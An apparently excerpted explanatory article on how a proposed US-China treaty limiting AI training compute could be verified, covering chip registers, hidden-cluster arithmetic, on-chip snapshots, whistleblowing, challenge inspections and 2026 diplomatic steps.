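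The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both countries would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site. The commentary describes this band as needing "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article.

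Under the November draft, the technical body would pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, because Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on checking for themselves. Each superpower's officials would therefore read the other's training code. The rule that developers may use only listed techniques limits what they would learn, since a run that contains nothing new gives away few secrets. *Article IV*, a different version on the web, is less strict. It treats 30 days of silence as approval and keeps information about declared runs from other states unless the agency finds a breach.

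### Accounting for every chip

The checks rely on compute accounting, which is somewhat like a financial audit. Each state declares its AI chips, explains how it has used them, and lets others look for chips it left out.

Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. The state would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a state couldn't report chips as broken and keep using them.

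Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Taiwan could stay outside the treaty and still accept inspections, as it does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

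Supply-chain records would not reliably show outsiders where every AI chip is. Huawei makes its own AI chips, so the best records of those are in China. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which sellers presumably recorded as going elsewhere, if at all. A chip's location also doesn't always show who is using it. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. A register covering only the United States and China would miss such a run.

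Even if the register is complete, the inspector still has to find out what the chips did. Over 90 days, a declared site with 10,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the chips' 16-bit peak. At the usual 30% to 50% of that peak, it would perform between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.8 × 10²⁵. If the operator declares work that adds up to the lower figure, the chips may have run inefficiently, or they may have run well and used the difference, which is 15 times the draft's ban threshold, for undeclared work.

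To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP at this site, the inspector would have to know the utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points, which nobody can do yet. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's utilisation and power use among their open research problems. An operator could also declare deliberately wasteful work to account for more hours.

### How much undeclared compute would matter

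The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to break the draft's limit and to match the estimate for GPT-5. It uses the draft's assumption that the chips reach half of their peak 8-bit speed. The last column gives the draft's judgement of how easily others could find a cluster of that size.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
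| 100 | 117 days | 16 years | Starts to become quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 19 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 58 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 6 days | Easy |

About 130 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. They would draw roughly 180 kilowatts, compared with about 3 megawatts for the cluster that DeepSeek reported for V3. In a country with a million registered chips, 130 is 0.013% of the total, and no register is likely to be that accurate. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to check, because exceeding it in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100s, or 1.3% of the total. The level of the limit therefore matters as much as the quality of the inspectors. Baker and colleagues' framework is meant for thousands of chips running for months, so it doesn't cover the smallest runs that the MIRI draft would ban.

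Somebody could download a strong open model and break the treaty's post-training limit without hiding any chips, because the draft lets groups of up to 16 H100s go undeclared and unmonitored. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues regard as impractical, but only 73 days to reach the 10²³ limit for post-training. In practice it would probably take longer, because the assumed efficiency is optimistic for reinforcement learning.

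### Checking the declared runs

Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early design for checking chips that a state has declared, and later ones share much of its structure. Each chip's firmware, its basic built-in software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a training transcript for every run. Inspectors would pick some chips, read out the snapshots, and ask the developer to show which run each one came from. A snapshot that no declared run can explain would be evidence of a secret run. Shavit's scheme also tracks chips from the factory, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

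Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a secret run used 10,000 of a million registered chips and left a snapshot on each one. Inspectors who read 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that took part. For a run on 130 chips, they would have to read about 23,000 to have the same chance.

The snapshots also stay on the chip after the run ends. Inspectors need this because a cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI limit in little more than a day, before anyone could reach the site.

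Shavit's scheme needs firmware that the chip's owner can't replace, which most chips in use lack. It also needs transcripts that are hard to forge, and attacks on proof-of-learning cast doubt on whether they are.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the July 2025 paper by Baker's group, sets out six ways to check compliance, which it calls layers:

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
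| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | What code a chip ran, and on which data | Each side may distrust the other's chipmakers; old chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network | What the chips sent one another | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors, plus replay of some work | Whether the declared work can be repeated and adds up to the measured total | Needs a computer cluster that both sides trust |
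| Whistleblowers | Secret runs and false declarations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Third parties can't easily check it |

Security features in chips would give inspectors the most detailed view of training. Some AI chips already block unapproved software at startup and can encrypt the work they are doing. But a Chinese operator might suspect that an American designer had built hidden functions into the chip, and an American inspector might suspect that the operator had since altered it. As one remedy, Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop a way to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design.

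Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem, because both states could inspect a simple device before installing it. Taps can't see traffic inside a rack, a limitation identified in work on the 2026 zero-knowledge scheme, and nobody has shown how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster did only what its operator declared. Sensors are cruder but measure something hard to fake. A power meter independently measures the whole site's power use, and a small trusted cluster can repeat a sample of the declared work to check whether the results match.

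The other layers rely on people, and states could start using them soon. How well they would work depends on how many people are involved in a secret run and how likely each is to report it. Scher and colleagues note that the DeepSeek-V3 report lists 199 authors. If each of 199 people had a 1% chance of reporting a secret run, independently of the others, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1%, that would fall to 18%. With only ten people involved, it would be 10% even if each had a 1% chance of reporting.

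To encourage whistleblowing, the MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, lets them report anonymously, and voids any contract that would silence them. Scher and colleagues added these protections because, in their view, the nuclear non-proliferation system doesn't protect informants from their own governments. They hesitate over cash rewards, which a government might see as payment for betraying it. Their rules for interviews are weaker because the researcher's home state may sit in, and few people would admit to a secret project in front of an official of the government that ordered it.

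Intelligence agencies could gather evidence without the other side's consent. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA, which has relied on states' intelligence in cases such as Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium. Their treaty would have states promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, or deliberately hide things from them, in language taken from the Cold War missile treaties. Its technical body would not have an intelligence service of its own.

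Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six layers, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. That is optimistic for the three layers that rely on people, since the paper describes their effectiveness as unclear. It also calls the layers largely independent, so a cheater who got past one would still face the rest. But whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same staff, and a state that can keep its engineers quiet defeats both. Chip features, taps and sensors also share a weakness, because they all sit in buildings that the suspected state controls.

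### Inspections

When somebody has credible information about a violation, the MIRI draft allows a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place the other state may not have declared. The host state has 24 hours to open the site, and inspectors may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country can face up to 20 such visits a year. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortened its deadlines. The convention gives a state up to ten days to answer a question about its conduct, and the draft gives it five, because a training run can finish quickly.

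A serious flaw in the procedure is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, because they are the council's first two members and it must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The inspected state also has a say in choosing the inspectors. A veto would look bad, and Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, as nuclear inspectors in effect do. But the draft gives each superpower a lawful way to refuse, so the accuser would have to rely on its own intelligence.

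### What the other methods could add

Estimates from public traces could justify a request for an inspection, but they couldn't prove a breach near the limit, just as they can't settle whether a model is slightly over the EU's threshold. An estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could show a breach, because even if it were 31 times too high, the margin of error for Epoch AI's worst grade, the model would still be above the draft's limit. Such estimates are possible only for models that outsiders can use or read about, and a state that broke the treaty would have strong reasons to keep its model secret.

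Tests on weights would be more useful under a treaty than they are now, because the technical body could demand checkpoints. Zhu's shuffling test could show whether a supposedly new model descends from an older one, and therefore whether the 10²⁴ or the 10²³ limit applies. Asking a model about recent events would help less than under a complete freeze, because the draft still allows small training runs.

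Satellites can detect large data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that national authorities would have to look for anything smaller using sales records, interviews and police powers. Those domestic searches would fail if the government itself were hiding the chips.

This treaty would let states keep running old models, so they would need to tell that apart from training new ones. The training rhythm that Kimpson's group detected in simulated power data would suit this purpose well. The draft proposes a blunter method, connecting the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training needs far more traffic between chips than serving does. The restriction would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow links, so the draft bans research into such methods.

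Replays and zero-knowledge proofs can verify only declared training runs. The MIRI draft has little need for the proofs because its inspectors would read the code and data directly. Proofs would matter more under a treaty that allowed frontier models, because developers would never show a rival their code and data.

### Could states verify a treaty now?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most encouraging of the studies that deliberately start from pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites, that better methods will quickly reduce the compute a model needs, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. On those assumptions, it concludes that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre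 computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

One proposed plan needs no speculative advance in technology. States would install simple, single-purpose devices in data centres and build one data centre, checked by all sides, that could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. The case for external devices is that states can add them to chips they already own and design them for inspection from the start.

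Others put more weight on verification features built into the chips. Baker and colleagues think these could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Scher and colleagues add that finer control over each chip would mean fewer intrusive visits and more freedom to use the chips for harmless work. But they cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and co-authors that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable state acting covertly, and they know of no significant progress since. Getting the features into use would then take another one to four years, depending on whether engineers could adapt existing chips or states had to wait for new ones, for a total of three to nine years.

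Yet Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, which seems to contradict the Oxford finding. The two groups make different assumptions about what governments would accept. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors stay on site with the chips, and any chip they can't monitor is kept switched off. Harack and colleagues want a system that armies and intelligence agencies could accept while still using AI in secret. States could start quite soon if they tolerated the first arrangement, but they would need the devices if they insisted on the second.

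Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 2 × 10²³ in five years, well below the level the draft bans and within reach of a small hidden cluster. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. That research is harder to verify than chips because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it.

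Some see the main obstacle as political. In negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States asked for at least seven on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which offered no more than three. Even seven would have left some doubt, so the governments were arguing about how much doubt to accept. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned only the tests that each side could check from outside, those in the air, in space and under water. It allowed tests underground, where, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect.

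An AI treaty could begin in the same way, with a limit high enough that a breach would need a large, visible site. That would be much easier to verify than the MIRI limits, but it would allow many models that MIRI considers too dangerous. New verification technology can also change which agreements are politically possible. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War let governments sign agreements they couldn't have signed before, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

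On the evidence so far, the Oxford timetable is plausible for runs that need thousands of chips, but nobody has shown how to verify a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP against a government determined to break it.

### Steps taken in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal to the US government. It asks the government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI does much of the research on AI. The signatories include Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the number of signatories on 28 July, and IFP later put it at over 1,300. The signatories argued that no company or country would slow down alone and that the world lacks the means to do it together, but they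 did not ask for a slowdown now.

In its report responding to the appeal, IFP writes that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying how others use AI chips, and that most of the promising ideas have never become working prototypes. A government that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. IFP warns that, without better tools, an agreement on "pacing" could in practice require a pause.

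IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and donors to build the tools. Its most interesting idea is a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for cheating without being caught and for proving that another team cheated. Much of the work on training logs advanced similarly, through attacks on published schemes. IFP also wants a pilot data centre with verification built in, and a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The hardware for an ideal test cluster alone might cost tens of millions of dollars.

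None of these proposals is a funded programme. Researchers' trials so far have been much smaller, such as clamping a probe around one GPU's power cables or replaying the training of models with up to 2 billion parameters.

In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside the leading AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). These evaluators would be well placed to hear about an undeclared run, but they would be checking safety for the company's own country and not for a rival. Amodei's plan also includes coordination with authoritarian governments, though he conceded that China's cooperation would be hard to get. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also lists domestic obstacles, including competition, the profit motive and resistance from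 President Trump.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments discussed AI during trade consultations on 21 September. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. Beijing calls this dialogue the "AI Dialogue" and Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains.

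In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), neither government mentions verification or limits on training. IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly with China. Under the MIRI draft, a dispute opens when one state asks about a suspicious site, and the other has 36 hours to acknowledge the question. The incident channel could also carry such questions, though neither government has so far promised to answer them.
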